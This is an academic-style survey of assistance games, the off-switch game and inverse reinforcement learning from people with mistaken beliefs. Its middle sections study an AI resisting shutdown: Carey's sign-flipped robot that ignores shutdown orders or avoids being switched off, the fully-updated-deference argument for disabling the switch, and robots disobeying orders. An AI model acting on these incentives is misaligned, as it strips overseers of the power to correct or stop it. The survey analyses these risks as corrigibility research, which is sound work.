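A person's correction overrules the robot's best guess. The robot gains from accepting corrections because the person is more likely to stop bad actions than good ones, and this gain has to be weighed against what the robot would lose if corrections were random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) criticises earlier work for assuming that the robot's belief is normally distributed and that human error follows a soft-max model, both of which it considers typically unrealistic. It shows that for any belief and any pattern of human error, the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

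A designer could make a robot defer more by making it less certain than the evidence justifies, but this would make it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the person's expected reward was highest when the robot's uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty lowered this reward more when the robot had more actions to choose from, because it also had to work out which one to propose.

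### How reliable the person has to be

Suppose that an action is worth +10 points with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, and that the person judges it correctly with probability p in either case. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points on average. If the robot defers, the person allows a good action with probability p and a bad one with probability 1 − p, so deferring yields

0.6·p·10 − 0.4·(1 − p)·10 = 10p − 4

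This is more than 2 only if p is above 0.6, which is also the robot's confidence that the action is good. When the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot should defer only to someone more likely to be right than its own best guess. If it were 95% sure the action was good, the person would have to be right more than 95% of the time.

Larger possible losses lower this threshold. If the robot is 95% sure that an action is worth +10 points, and the action is otherwise worth −100, deferring is better when p is above about 0.66. People may also judge more accurately when more is at stake. Under the Boltzmann rule, even the careless person from the floor example, with β = 0.25, would judge a 10-point difference correctly 92% of the time.

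The robot may not know p. Suppose, in the original example, that p is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9:

| Robot's choice | Reward if p = 0.5 | Reward if p = 0.9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Learn p, then choose | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |

If the robot doesn't know p, it does best by deferring, which yields an average of 3 points. If it could learn p first, it would act when p is 0.5 and defer when p is 0.9, for an average of 3.5. Calibration questions that revealed p would therefore be worth asking if they reduced the score by less than 0.5 points. In this example, the robot loses 1 point by trusting an unreliable person and 3 by ignoring a reliable one.

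### Improving on a person's orders

In the off-switch game, the person can only allow an action or stop it. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) considers a person who orders a particular action at every step and a robot that may carry out that action or choose another. It compares a robot that always obeys with one that infers θ from all the orders so far and takes the best action under that estimate.

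"Should Robots be Obedient?" proves that if the robot has the right model and acts on its average estimate of the person's reward parameters, θ, it never gets less reward in expectation than an obedient robot. Over time it gets more, unless the person is perfectly rational. For example, if someone orders the dry route nine times and the wet one once under the same conditions, the wet order was probably a slip. A less reliable person leaves more room for improvement, but the robot takes longer to learn from their orders. Once it has learned θ, it obeys only the orders that are best for the person.

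A simpler robot ignores any prior and uses the θ that makes the person's orders most likely. It follows the first order whenever some possible θ would make that order the best choice, so at the start it is at least as obedient as any other robot that acts on an estimate of θ. Assuming the wrong β does not change its actions, because scaling β has the same effect on the likelihood of the orders as scaling θ. A robot with a prior is more sensitive to a wrong β, because β determines how much evidence it needs to move its estimate away from the prior.

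A model that lacks something the person cares about does more damage. Suppose three routes take 4, 6 and 8 steps, and only the 6-step route is dry. The person orders the 6-step route, but the robot's model includes only length. Someone who dislikes walking would choose 4 steps and someone who enjoys it would choose 8, so the robot treats the order as a mistake and disobeys. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots with missing features sometimes earned less than the obedient robot. Robots with irrelevant extra features were too obedient at first, but eventually did as well as a robot with the right model. Hadfield-Menell notes in his 2021 thesis that a robot with missing features can keep choosing bad actions indefinitely, even as it receives more orders.

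Milli and colleagues suggest a way for a robot to detect that its model is missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether it would have followed that order if it had received no others. If it often would not have, its model probably lacks a feature, and it should keep obeying. In simulation, this helped robots with missing features and did not harm those with complete models. But the simulated people made only random mistakes, not systematic ones.

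### Errors in the robot's own design

People need an off switch most when a robot's design is faulty, but the arguments for deferring assume that the robot's model is correct. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen when the model is wrong. Carey uses the term *corrigible*, which Soares and colleagues discussed in 2015, for a system that accepts correction. Such a system shuts down when told to, does not press the shutdown button itself or stop people from pressing it, and builds only systems that also obey shutdown commands.

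In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 point and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 points or −50. Only the person knows which. In one robot out of ten, a programming error reverses a sign, so the robot calculates +54 where the true value is −50. This robot believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54 points, and both are better than 1. It may learn which case it is in from the person's order, even an order to shut down, but it will still take the risky action. The error therefore loses 50 points in 5% of games, which lowers the average by 2.5 points. Since the most anyone can earn in a game is 2, the average is negative whatever the person does.

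If the designer hard-codes the robot to shut down on command, the person can order the safe action and then switch off any robot that disobeys. This yields 1 point from each working robot and 0 from each faulty one, or 0.9 on average. However, a faulty robot that knows about the hard-coding will avoid any situation where the person can switch it off.

Rewarding the robot for shutting down does not solve this, because a large reward also makes a working robot shut down when it should be helping. A designer could instead give the robot exactly the reward it would have received by continuing. The robot would then have no reason to disable the button just to prevent shutdown, but even a tiny side benefit, such as reusing the button's parts, would be enough to make it do so.

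Carey also shows that a robot can pass the check for missing features and still be dangerous. Suppose it treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. It will predict the person's orders perfectly, then carry out the bad action every time. If the good action is shutting down, the robot will ignore every shutdown order after the test period. Carey therefore recommends a small, separately verified shutdown module that works even when the rest of the robot's software is wrong. The robot would also need an incentive to keep the module. Carey thinks this is feasible but does not show how to provide it.

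### When the robot expects to learn more

A robot with a correct program may also lose its reason to defer as it learns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that the robot's only source of information in their game is the person's decision about the switch. If it had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what the person wants and then decide for itself.

In the example with p = 0.9, deferring yields 5 points. A robot that disabled its switch and learned the action's true value without losing any points would act only when the action was good, and would average 6 points. If it learned this value but left the switch working, it would average 5.4, because the person would still stop one good action in ten. Disabling the switch therefore adds 0.6 points, provided that the robot learns the true value.

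The Arbital page *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a general objection. Imagine an AI that considers three goals equally likely and starts pursuing the first. It sees its programmers reach for the off switch and concludes that the first goal is wrong. Shutting down may now be better than pursuing a compromise between the other two, because the programmers know which one is right. But if the AI expects to learn which goal is right, it may do better still by staying on and pursuing that goal once it finds out, so it has a reason to resist shutdown.

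Giving the AI doubts it can never resolve does not help. If it can't learn which goal is right from anything people do, it can't learn this from their attempt to switch it off. It would act on the average of the goals it still considered possible.

One reply is that an AI no longer needs to defer once it has learned the right goal. Milli and colleagues' results support this, since a robot with the right model eventually serves a person better than an obedient robot does. According to Arbital, an AI that reliably ended up with the right goal would be safe, but it is doubtful that anyone knows how to write down a starting belief that would lead there. The dispute therefore depends on whether more evidence would correct the AI's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann's results give a reason to doubt that it would, because behaviour alone does not determine the reward.

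To illustrate the problem, Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. If its model allows no doubt about the paperclips, learning more about people will improve its choice of colour but won't change the plan.

An AI's incentive to disable its switch matters only if it can do so. A simple robot that cannot interfere with its switch can still ignore other kinds of correction if it becomes confident in the wrong goal.

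### People who teach on purpose

How much a robot learns from a correction depends on what it assumes about why the person made it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) shows that a robot can misunderstand even a perfectly rational person if it assumes the person is thinking only of the task.

In one example, a person and a robot are building a shape from blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The person adds one more, then the robot adds another. Under goal A, both new blocks belong at the side. Under goal B, one belongs at the side and the other on top, in either order. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1.

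Suppose the robot initially gives goal A a probability of 0.2, but A is what the person wants. They put their block at the side. Someone with goal B would do the same half the time, so the robot's belief in A rises only to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3

The robot still thinks B is more likely, so it puts its block on top. If the person had put theirs on top, the robot would have been certain of B, so the two end up with the wrong shape whatever the person does. This happens whenever the robot's initial belief in A is below 1/3, no matter how rational it assumes the person to be.

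A person who expects the robot to reason like this can choose a more informative action. If they want B, they should put their block on top, because the robot will then infer that goal. A robot that knows the person reasons this way can therefore infer goal A from a block at the side. The person loses nothing by signalling either goal.

Lazarski and Fisac prove that this works whenever no two goals share a best signalling action and signalling does not reduce the reward. One round of reasoning about each other is then enough for the person and robot to do as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start. The robot is corrigible in the sense that the person can make it pursue any goal on its list, whatever it believed at first.

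The proof assumes that the person knows their goal, teaches on purpose and becomes perfectly rational in the limit. It also assumes that the robot's list contains the true goal, so the result does not resolve Carey's objection. Signals from less reliable people are weaker. For example, suppose the robot has the same initial belief of 0.2 and the person expects it to choose its response with β = 1. According to Lazarski and Fisac's formulas, a block at the side then raises the robot's belief in A to 0.71 if the person has β = 5. If the person has β = 2, the belief rises only to 0.42 and the robot still builds the wrong shape.

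The robot can also do worse if it expects the person to be teaching when they are not. If the person is rational but thinks only of the task, a robot that treats their actions as signals will build A half the time when they want B. When goal A has an initial probability of 0.2, the pair earns an average of 1.2 points, compared with 1.6 if the robot does not look for signals and 2 if the person is teaching. Lazarski and Fisac argue that looking for signals still gives the person more control over what the robot does, but they tested the method only in calculations for the block example. Hadfield-Menell found a similar risk in another assistance problem, where strategies based on signals could learn optimally but do arbitrarily badly if the robot misread the person's code.

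## What the person believes about how the environment responds

People can pursue a clear goal carefully and still miss it because they misjudge what their actions will do. Suppose someone is steering a trolley along a row of polished tiles. It slides one tile further after they brake, but they expect it to stop at once. They want it on tile 5, so they brake there, and it stops on tile 6.

A robot that ignores this false belief will conclude that the person wanted tile 6. Suppose the robot knows that the person wants either tile 5 or tile 6, values that tile at 2 points and any other at 0, and chooses whether to brake on tile 4, 5 or 6 with β = 2. Someone who knew about the slide would brake on tile 5 with probability 0.96 if they wanted tile 6, and 0.02 if they wanted tile 5. If the robot starts from even odds and assumes the person knows about the slide, seeing them brake on tile 5 makes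 it 98% sure that they want tile 6. If it assumes instead that they expect no slide, the same action makes it 98% sure that they want tile 5.

A person's false belief about the environment distorts the inferred reward only if it changes what the person does. In 2022, Hong and colleagues simulated people moving on grids where 30% of moves went astray, but the simulated people believed this happened less often. The error in the inferred reward tracked how much the false belief changed their behaviour more closely than how wrong the belief was.

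### Learning beliefs from tasks with known rewards

In Chan and colleagues' simulations, the robot knew in advance what form the optimists' false beliefs took. Reddy and colleagues instead estimate the believed dynamics T̂ from a person's actions. The evidence about T̂ is in the person's choice of action, which also depends on the reward. How the trolley then slides reveals only the real dynamics T.

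Their solution is to start with tasks where the robot knows the reward. If the robot marks tile 5 with tape and asks the person to stop there, a person who brakes on tile 5 can't be aiming for tile 6. If the robot starts out thinking the person is equally likely to expect a slide or not, seeing them brake on tile 5 once makes it 98% sure that they don't expect one, and seeing it a second time raises this to 99.97%.

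For larger problems, the robot fits the values Qᵢ that the person assigns to actions in each task i, together with a single T̂ that all the tasks share. It minimises

Σᵢ Σ₍observed s,a₎ −ln πᵢ(a|s) + (ρ/2)·Σᵢ Σ₍all s,a₎ δᵢ(s,a)²

where πᵢ is the Boltzmann choice rule with β = 1, and

δᵢ(s,a) = Qᵢ(s,a) − Σₛ′ T̂(s′|s,a)·[Rᵢ(s,a,s′) + γ·Vᵢ(s′)]

The first sum is small when the values Qᵢ make the observed actions likely. The second penalises values that nobody with the beliefs T̂ would hold, and ρ sets the size of the penalty. Vᵢ(s′) is a smoothed maximum of the values available in the next state. The robot then uses T̂ to infer rewards in new tasks.

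Knowing the reward does not remove all the ambiguity. With only one target, the robot can explain everything the person did by supposing that they expected those actions to lead straight to it. Reddy and colleagues limit this in two ways. One is to use several targets, since the same action in the same place can't lead straight to all of them. The other is to assume that the person expects only outcomes that some real action could produce:

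T̂(s′|s,a) = Σ_b T(s′|s,b)·f(b|s,a)

Here f(b|s,a) is the probability that someone who takes action a expects the effect of action b. On a grid of 49 tiles with four moves, this reduces the number of unknowns in T̂ from 9,408 to 588. It can represent someone who has confused the left and right buttons, but not someone who thinks that leaving the grid on the left brings them back on the right, because no real move does that.

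Reddy and colleagues' 2018 simulations used a 7 × 7 grid, with each tile as the target in turn and 1,000 demonstrations per target. One simulated person mixed up the four moves the same way everywhere, and another mixed them up differently in different places. The estimates of T̂ improved with more targets and were much better for the first person. The assumption about intended actions also helped with the first person but had mixed effects with the second.

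Another simulated person steered an object with arrow keys that controlled its acceleration. The person thought the keys set its speed and forgot about inertia, so the object swung back and forth around the target or left the area. The method identified both mistakes.

Reddy and colleagues then tested whether knowing T̂ improves the inferred reward. On the grid, standard inverse reinforcement learning failed when it assumed the confused person knew the real dynamics, but recovered accurate rewards when it used the fitted T̂. A method that estimated rewards and beliefs together, without any tasks with known rewards, did better than chance but much worse than fitting the beliefs first.

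### Translating commands into intended effects

A robot that knows T̂ can help a person without knowing their goal. When the person gives a command aᴴ, T̂ predicts the result they expect, and the robot looks for the command whose real result comes closest:

a = the action that minimises KL( T̂(·|s,aᴴ) ‖ T(·|s,a) )

The KL divergence here measures how far the real result would be from the expected one. If the trolley also has an emergency brake that stops it at once, the robot applies it whenever the person presses the ordinary brake. The method fails when no available command has the expected effect. It also fails once the person learns about the slide, because they then brake one tile early and the robot stops the trolley short.

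Reddy and colleagues tried this in 2018 with 12 people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. After a short practice, each person attempted 45 landings with assistance and 45 without, in an order that varied between people. Unassisted players behaved as though they underestimated gravity, and the fitted T̂ described a slower version of the game.

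Assistance significantly increased the rate of successful landings and reduced the rate of crashes (p < 0.0001 for both). People switched between thrusters more quickly with assistance, making 84 actions per minute compared with 18 without it. On a seven-point scale, their average agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

These results show that the assistance worked, but they are weaker evidence that it worked by inferring what people believed about the physics. The assistance also slowed the spacecraft by 30% on average, which might help someone who understands the physics perfectly but can't react in time. The study did not include a version that only slowed the spacecraft. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort. The model for each participant came from earlier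 participants' games, and that participant's own unassisted games later produced the same model. The study therefore found a mistake that people shared, but did not test whether the method can tell one person's beliefs from another's.

The fitted models were also small, with at most seven parameters in the continuous tasks. Reddy and colleagues say larger models would need better ways to limit the ambiguity.

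### Assuming that the person is right

Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, address a different problem, in which the robot doesn't know the real dynamics either. They define three unknowns: the reward, the real dynamics T and the believed dynamics T̂. The robot chooses the values that maximise

Σ [ ln π(a|s; R,T̂) + ln T(s′|s,a) ]

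The sum covers every observed step. The actions provide evidence about R and T̂, while the transitions provide evidence about T. But Herman and colleagues set T̂ equal to T in their experiments, which assumes that the person's beliefs are correct. The robot can then learn about the real environment from actions as well as transitions. If a skilled walker keeps going around a forest, this suggests the forest is hard to cross, even if the robot has never seen anyone enter it.

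They tested this on a grid made from a satellite image. A simulated walker moved in the intended direction 80% of the time on open ground but only 30% in the forest. The robot had to estimate 45 parameters of the dynamics along with the reward. It needed far fewer demonstrations than two methods that estimated the dynamics from transitions alone, and its estimates also gave better predictions on a second satellite image.

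The simulated walker knew the terrain. If they had wrongly thought the forest was impassable, they would have avoided it in the same way, and the robot would have adopted their mistake. Observed transitions could correct this mistake only in places the walker visited, and people avoid places they wrongly believe are dangerous.

### Choosing how far to trust the person's beliefs

Between assuming that the person is right and allowing any belief at all, there is a range of compromises. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, control the choice with one number, λ. Their robot looks for the reward R and believed dynamics T̂ that maximise the average of

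ln π(a|s; R,T̂) + λ·ln T̂(s′|s,a)

The second term rewards beliefs that would have predicted what happened. With λ near zero, the robot fits only the actions and puts almost no restriction on the person's beliefs. With a large λ, it assumes the person predicts the environment accurately. Wei and colleagues compare Herman and colleagues' method to using a very small λ, but setting T̂ equal to T in that method's formula gives exactly λ = 1.

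In the trolley example, suppose the robot considers two explanations for braking on tile 5. Either the person wants tile 5 and thinks a slide has a 5% chance, or they want tile 6 and think a slide has a 95% chance. The actions fit both about equally well. Each slide the robot sees multiplies the odds in favour of the second explanation by 19 to the power λ. After ten slides, the odds have barely changed if λ = 0.001, but if λ = 0.5 they have grown by a factor of about 2.5 million, and the robot is practically certain that the person wanted tile 6.

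More data can't correct this conclusion, because Wei and colleagues' prior includes a term for every observed transition. Its influence therefore grows as fast as that of the evidence from the actions, whereas the influence of an ordinary prior fades as evidence accumulates.

In one test, a simulated expert crossed a 5 × 5 grid to the top right corner. The robot saw 100 trajectories of 50 steps and had to estimate how likely each tile was to be the target.

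| Method | Probability on the corner | Probability on the corner and the two tiles beside it |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.001 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| λ = 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| λ = 10 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| Dynamics fitted first, then reward | 0.36 | 0.39 |

With the smallest λ, the fitted T̂ included diagonal moves towards the corner, which the grid does not allow. The robot attributed the expert's choices partly to optimism about where moves lead, so it needed less reward at the corner to explain them. A larger λ reduced this error, but the test favoured trusting the expert's beliefs because they were accurate. It does not show which λ would work for someone who is wrong about the grid.

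A large λ also helps in situations that the data do not cover. Fitting R and T̂ together makes T̂ predict bad outcomes for whatever the robot might try there, so the robot learns to stay near what it has seen the expert do. On simulated running and hopping robots, Wei and colleagues' two algorithms outperformed the alternatives in six of nine settings. They also handle continuous actions, such as how hard to brake, which Reddy and colleagues' method cannot easily do. But these scores measure how well the robot moves, not whether the algorithms correctly infer anyone's beliefs, and Wei and colleagues leave biased human demonstrators to future work.

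### Comparisons that leave beliefs out

Showing the person what happens can make some of their beliefs irrelevant. On the tiled floor, someone who minds wet tiles takes the detour as often as someone who wrongly thinks the shortcut takes 8 steps. Suppose the robot shows them recordings of both routes, so they can see that the shortcut takes 4 steps, and asks which they prefer. With β = 2, the person who minds the wet will prefer the detour 98% of the time, and the person with the false belief only 2%. If the two explanations start out equally likely, one answer provides 0.87 bits of information about which is correct, whereas watching the person walk provides none.

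This works partly because both recordings end on the same tile. Marklund and Van Roy (*Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, 2024) point out that people also judge a recording by what they expect to happen after it ends. In one example, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly, and wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right. This person will prefer a recording in which the robot moves left, away from the treasure. If the robot assumes the person knows how the grid works, it will infer a large reward on the left.

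Marklund and Van Roy therefore give each recording the score

Σ r(s,a) + V(final state)

where r is the reward for each step shown and V is how much the person expects to gain afterwards, whether or not they are right. The robot fits r and V separately, so the false belief about the grid affects V and leaves r alone. In a simulation on a 5 × 5 grid, it recovered the same reward from two people with the same goal, only one of whom believed that the grid wrapped around. This took about 15,000 comparisons of very short recordings to reach a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. When both recordings ended in the same place, V cancelled out and the robot learned faster.

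*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same model of choice. In chess, for example, a person may prefer a recording that ends with the capture of a queen only because they expect the capture to lead to a win. A robot that counted the capture as a reward might pursue queens even when that made it less likely to win.

Marklund and Van Roy's proof assumes that the person uses the same beliefs to imagine how every recording continues. This assumption fails if they learn from the recordings that the grid has walls, because their beliefs then change partway through. The method also relies on people knowing what happened in the part they judge. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) considers people who see only some of that part, and represents their belief as a probability for each trajectory that could have produced what they saw. If someone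 sees a robot arrive and thinks there is a 30% chance that it crossed a wet tile, their rating will reflect 0.3 wet steps. The robot can allow for this only if it knows what they believed.

### Correcting a belief or asking about it

A robot can also correct a suspected false belief and see whether the person changes what they do. If someone takes the detour because they think something is blocking the shortcut, a photograph of the clear floor should make them switch routes. Someone who dislikes the wet or is following a rule will keep taking the detour. The test fails if the person doesn't look at or trust the photograph, or keeps taking the detour out of habit. A photograph also shows only the state of the floor, so it can't correct a mistake about how far a trolley slides.

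To choose what to show, the robot needs some idea what the person has missed. Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, estimate what a human teammate believes about the current state of a household as people and robots move around it. They tested this in simulation and on a real robot, and used the estimates to offer help. They estimate beliefs about where things are, not about how things respond to actions.

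Asking people what they expect is more direct. The answer to "Where will the trolley stop if you brake here?" depends only on T̂, not on which tile the person wants. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (2024) describes a procedure that tests people's understanding of a robot's reward function, uses their answers to update a set of possible beliefs, and then picks demonstrations to fill the gaps in their understanding. A designer could adapt this procedure to test beliefs about the dynamics instead.

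People's answers to such questions can differ from how they act. A person who plans with a simplified model to save effort may describe the slide correctly but forget it while steering. Another may brake at the right moment but be unable to say how far the trolley slides. A robot built to predict what people do should therefore check their answers against their actions in a task with a known reward. Asking about everything is also impractical, since a floor with 100 tiles and four moves per tile would need 400 questions, even if every move had only one expected result.

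### Goals that people leave unsaid

False beliefs also affect what people ask for. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) describes a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum without knowing that the city has a metro. The tourist expects to cross the river and walk through the centre, and may want to, but does not say so because every route they can imagine does both. A robot that plans a metro journey would satisfy the request but disappoint a tourist who wanted to do those things.

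Tulli and colleagues call a state a *bottleneck* if every route to the goal passes through it. They assume that any unstated goals are bottlenecks in the person's model of the task. The robot doesn't know this model exactly but has a set of possible models. To test a state in one of these models, it attaches a large penalty to that state and a small reward to the goal. If the best plan still has a positive value, there is a way around the state, so the state is not a bottleneck.

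The robot collects the bottlenecks from all the models, works out which of them it can visit on a single trip, and then asks only the questions it needs. Suppose these bottlenecks are the river, the centre and an old gate, and the gate is closed. The robot first asks whether the tourist wants to pass through the gate. If the tourist says no, the robot can take them across the river and through the centre without asking anything else. If the tourist says yes, no plan will satisfy them, so the robot can stop asking. Tulli and colleagues prove that asking first about places the robot can't reach minimises the expected number of questions if yes and no answers are equally likely.

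In simulations on 4 × 4 grids, the method needed an average of 2.0 to 3.3 questions, depending on the type of grid, compared with 3.7 to 4.8 for asking about every candidate. On 8 × 8 grids, it needed 3.2 questions instead of 11.6 in three of the four environments, but no fewer in the fourth, which consisted of rooms joined by doorways. Each configuration had only three runs, and the calculations for the larger grids took about five minutes.

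Tulli and colleagues have so far tested the method only with simulated people, who always answered truthfully. The method fails if the set of possible models omits the person's own, or if the person wants something they know is avoidable but forget to mention. Asking few questions can also cause unnecessary detours. If the robot can visit every candidate on one trip, it asks nothing and visits them all, so a tourist who only wanted to reach the museum might still have to walk across the river.

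## Learning the real dynamics and choosing where to watch the person

A person's choice can reveal different things about their reward in different environments. If a robot does not know the real dynamics T, it has to explore before it can interpret the choice. It can pick the conditions in which it watches the person if it knows T and can change the environment. The methods below assume that the person knows how the environment responds, so T̂ equals T.

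### Interpreting advice in an unknown environment

*Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) describes a robot at the start of four paths, each leading to a different object. A person tells the robot which path to take. The person may recommend the path to a carrot even though they would rather have the treasure, because the treasure is very hard to reach. The robot can't tell how much the person values the treasure until it knows how hard that path is.

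Suppose the carrot is worth 1 point and its path always succeeds, while the path to the treasure succeeds with probability p. The person's advice then shows only that the treasure is worth at most 1/p points, which is 2 points if p is 0.5 and 10 points if p is 0.1. A robot that knows only that p is between 0.1 and 0.5 has to allow for the treasure being worth as much as 10 points.

Lindner and colleagues call a reward function *feasible* if the person's policy is optimal under it. Leaving out the time step, every feasible reward function has the form

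r(s,a) = V(s) − Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a)·V(s′) − A(s,a)

where V(s) is the reward still to come from state s, and A(s,a) is what the person would lose by taking action a there. A is zero for the actions the person takes and can be zero or more for the others. The robot has to estimate both T and the person's policy π. For every feasible reward r, the set that the robot works out from its estimates contains a reward r_est with

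|r(s,a) − r_est(s,a)| ≤ A(s,a)·|π(a|s) − π_est(a|s)| + Σₛ′ V(s′)·|T(s′|s,a) − T_est(s′|s,a)|

Errors about the dynamics therefore matter in proportion to the value of the outcome they concern. If the robot's estimate of the chance of reaching a treasure worth 5 points is off by 0.1, the inferred reward can be off by 0.5, while the same error about reaching an empty room does no harm.

Exploration makes the robot's picture of the feasible set more accurate, but the set itself still contains many reward functions, including constant ones.

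### Where to explore

In 2021, Metelli and colleagues analysed a robot with a simulator that could show the result of any action in any state. Lindner and colleagues' robot has no simulator, so it has to reach a state to learn about it. At each step it sees where its action leads and what the person would have done. Its uncertainty about the reward, C(s,a), shrinks with the square root of the number of visits, so halving the uncertainty takes four times as many visits.

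The simple version of their algorithm, AceIRL, plans as though this uncertainty were a reward:

E(s,a) = C(s,a) + Σₛ′ T_est(s′|s,a)·maxₐ′ E(s′,a′)

The robot chooses the actions with the largest E, so it will pass through places it knows well to reach one it knows little about. The full version predicts how much each way of exploring would reduce the uncertainty over the next batch of trips, and it counts only uncertainty that affects policies that could still be close to optimal. Both versions stop when four times the largest E at the starting point is below the target error ε.

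Lindner and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed is at most of the order of

H⁵ · R²ₘₐₓ · S · A / ε²

apart from logarithmic factors. H is the number of steps in the task, Rₘₐₓ the largest possible reward per step, S the number of states and A the number of actions. For a 10-step task on a floor of 100 tiles with four moves, rewards of at most 1 and an error of 1 point, this comes to 40 million samples. Doubling the length of the task multiplies the figure by 32. This is a worst case, and a second bound can be much lower if every alternative to the person's choice is clearly worse.

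The algorithm needed far fewer samples in the 2022 simulations. The table shows how many samples it took to bring regret below 0.4 when the robot explored in batches of 50 trips. Regret is scaled so that 0 is optimal and 1 is the worst possible policy.

| Method | Four paths | Double chain of states |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator, all states sampled evenly | 1,900 | 1,980 |
| AceIRL, full version | 10,780 | 11,580 |
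| AceIRL, simple version | 24,180 | 16,240 |
| Random exploration | 17,840 | 23,640 |

The simple version did worse than random exploration on the four paths. The full version lost most of its advantage there when the robot explored in batches of 200 trips, and it did about as well as random exploration on three smaller problems. The method also requires a person who never makes mistakes and can give advice wherever the robot goes, and it does not account for places where exploring would break a constraint.

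Lindner and colleagues noted that Bayesian methods for choosing where to ask for advice had no comparable guarantees. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues write in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that Bajgar and colleagues provided some in 2025.

### Comparisons and an inexact model

Errors in a robot's model of the dynamics can also distort what it learns from comparisons, if it needs that model to work out what happened in the trajectories the person compared. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, analyse a robot that cannot observe the state directly. It learns a model of the dynamics and of its own sensors, uses the model to estimate which states each trajectory passed through, and then fits a reward to the person's comparisons.

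They divide the error in the inferred reward into three parts. The first comes from the limited number of comparisons and disappears as the person answers more. The second comes from a technical adjustment that keeps the estimate stable. The third comes from using the wrong model, and more comparisons do not remove it. For example, suppose a person loses 4 points on a wet tile that the robot's camera cannot see. One route crosses the tile half the time, so the person values that route 2 points lower than a dry one. If the robot's model puts the chance of crossing at 30%, the robot will infer a penalty of 2/0.3, or about 6.7 points, however many comparisons it collects.

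An error about the current state can also carry over into the robot's estimate of the next one. Zolnouri and Cayci prove that these errors stay bounded if

α = (1 − κ_P)·(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1

Here κ_P measures, from 0 to 1, how much the possible next states overlap when the same action starts from different states, and κ_Φ measures, on the same scale, how much the sensor readings from different states overlap. If κ_P is 0.8 and κ_Φ is 0.5, α is 0.5, and the expected error is at most twice the limit on the error that one step adds. The condition excludes many ordinary environments. For example, on a floor where steps almost always land where people intend, κ_P is close to 0, so the condition fails unless the sensor readings give almost no information about the state. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a robot might still do well on such a floor without this guarantee.

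### Two floors that separate two rewards

Even a robot that knows the dynamics perfectly may be unable to identify the reward in one environment. Suppose a floor has just two tiles, one dry and one wet. At each step, the person heads for one of them, and staying put counts as heading for the tile they are on. They have β = 2 and a discount factor of 0.5. The robot considers two explanations:

- The person loses 4 points for every step that they begin on the wet tile.
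- The person doesn't mind being on the wet tile, but loses 2 points whenever they head for it, perhaps because they are embarrassed to be seen doing so.

If people always reach the tile they head for, heading for the wet one loses them 2 points under either explanation. Under the first, the 4-point loss comes one step later, so discounting halves it. The person will head for the dry tile 98% of the time in both cases, so the robot cannot learn which explanation is right, however long it watches.

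Now suppose the floor moves, so that people land on either tile at random, whichever one they head for. Someone who dislikes being on the wet tile then has no reason to prefer either direction, but someone who dislikes heading for it still has a reason to head for the other tile.

| Floor | Minds being on the wet tile | Minds heading for it |
|---|---|---|
| People land where they intend | 98% head for the dry tile | 98% head for the dry tile |
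| People land at random | 50% | 98% |

Between two and five choices on the random floor would usually be enough to make the robot 95% sure of the right explanation.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove a general version of this result. For a Boltzmann-rational person with a known β, the reward functions that fit a policy π in one environment are exactly those of the form

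r(s,a) = (1/β)·ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ·Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a)·v(s′)

where v can assign any number to each state. On a floor with 100 tiles and four moves, this leaves 100 numbers undetermined. If the robot watches the same person, or someone with the same reward, in a second environment, it gets another expression of this form with its own 100 unknown numbers. The two expressions must be equal for every tile and move, which gives 400 equations for 200 unknowns. If the environments differ enough, these equations determine the reward up to an added constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) puts the condition in terms of potential shaping: no pattern of bonuses and penalties, apart from a constant, may cancel out in both environments.

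Amin and Singh's earlier method needed several suitably chosen environments and could not recover the scale of the reward. Two environments can be enough here because how often a Boltzmann-rational person chooses each action shows how strongly they prefer one to another, and the known β fixes the scale.

### How different the environments must be

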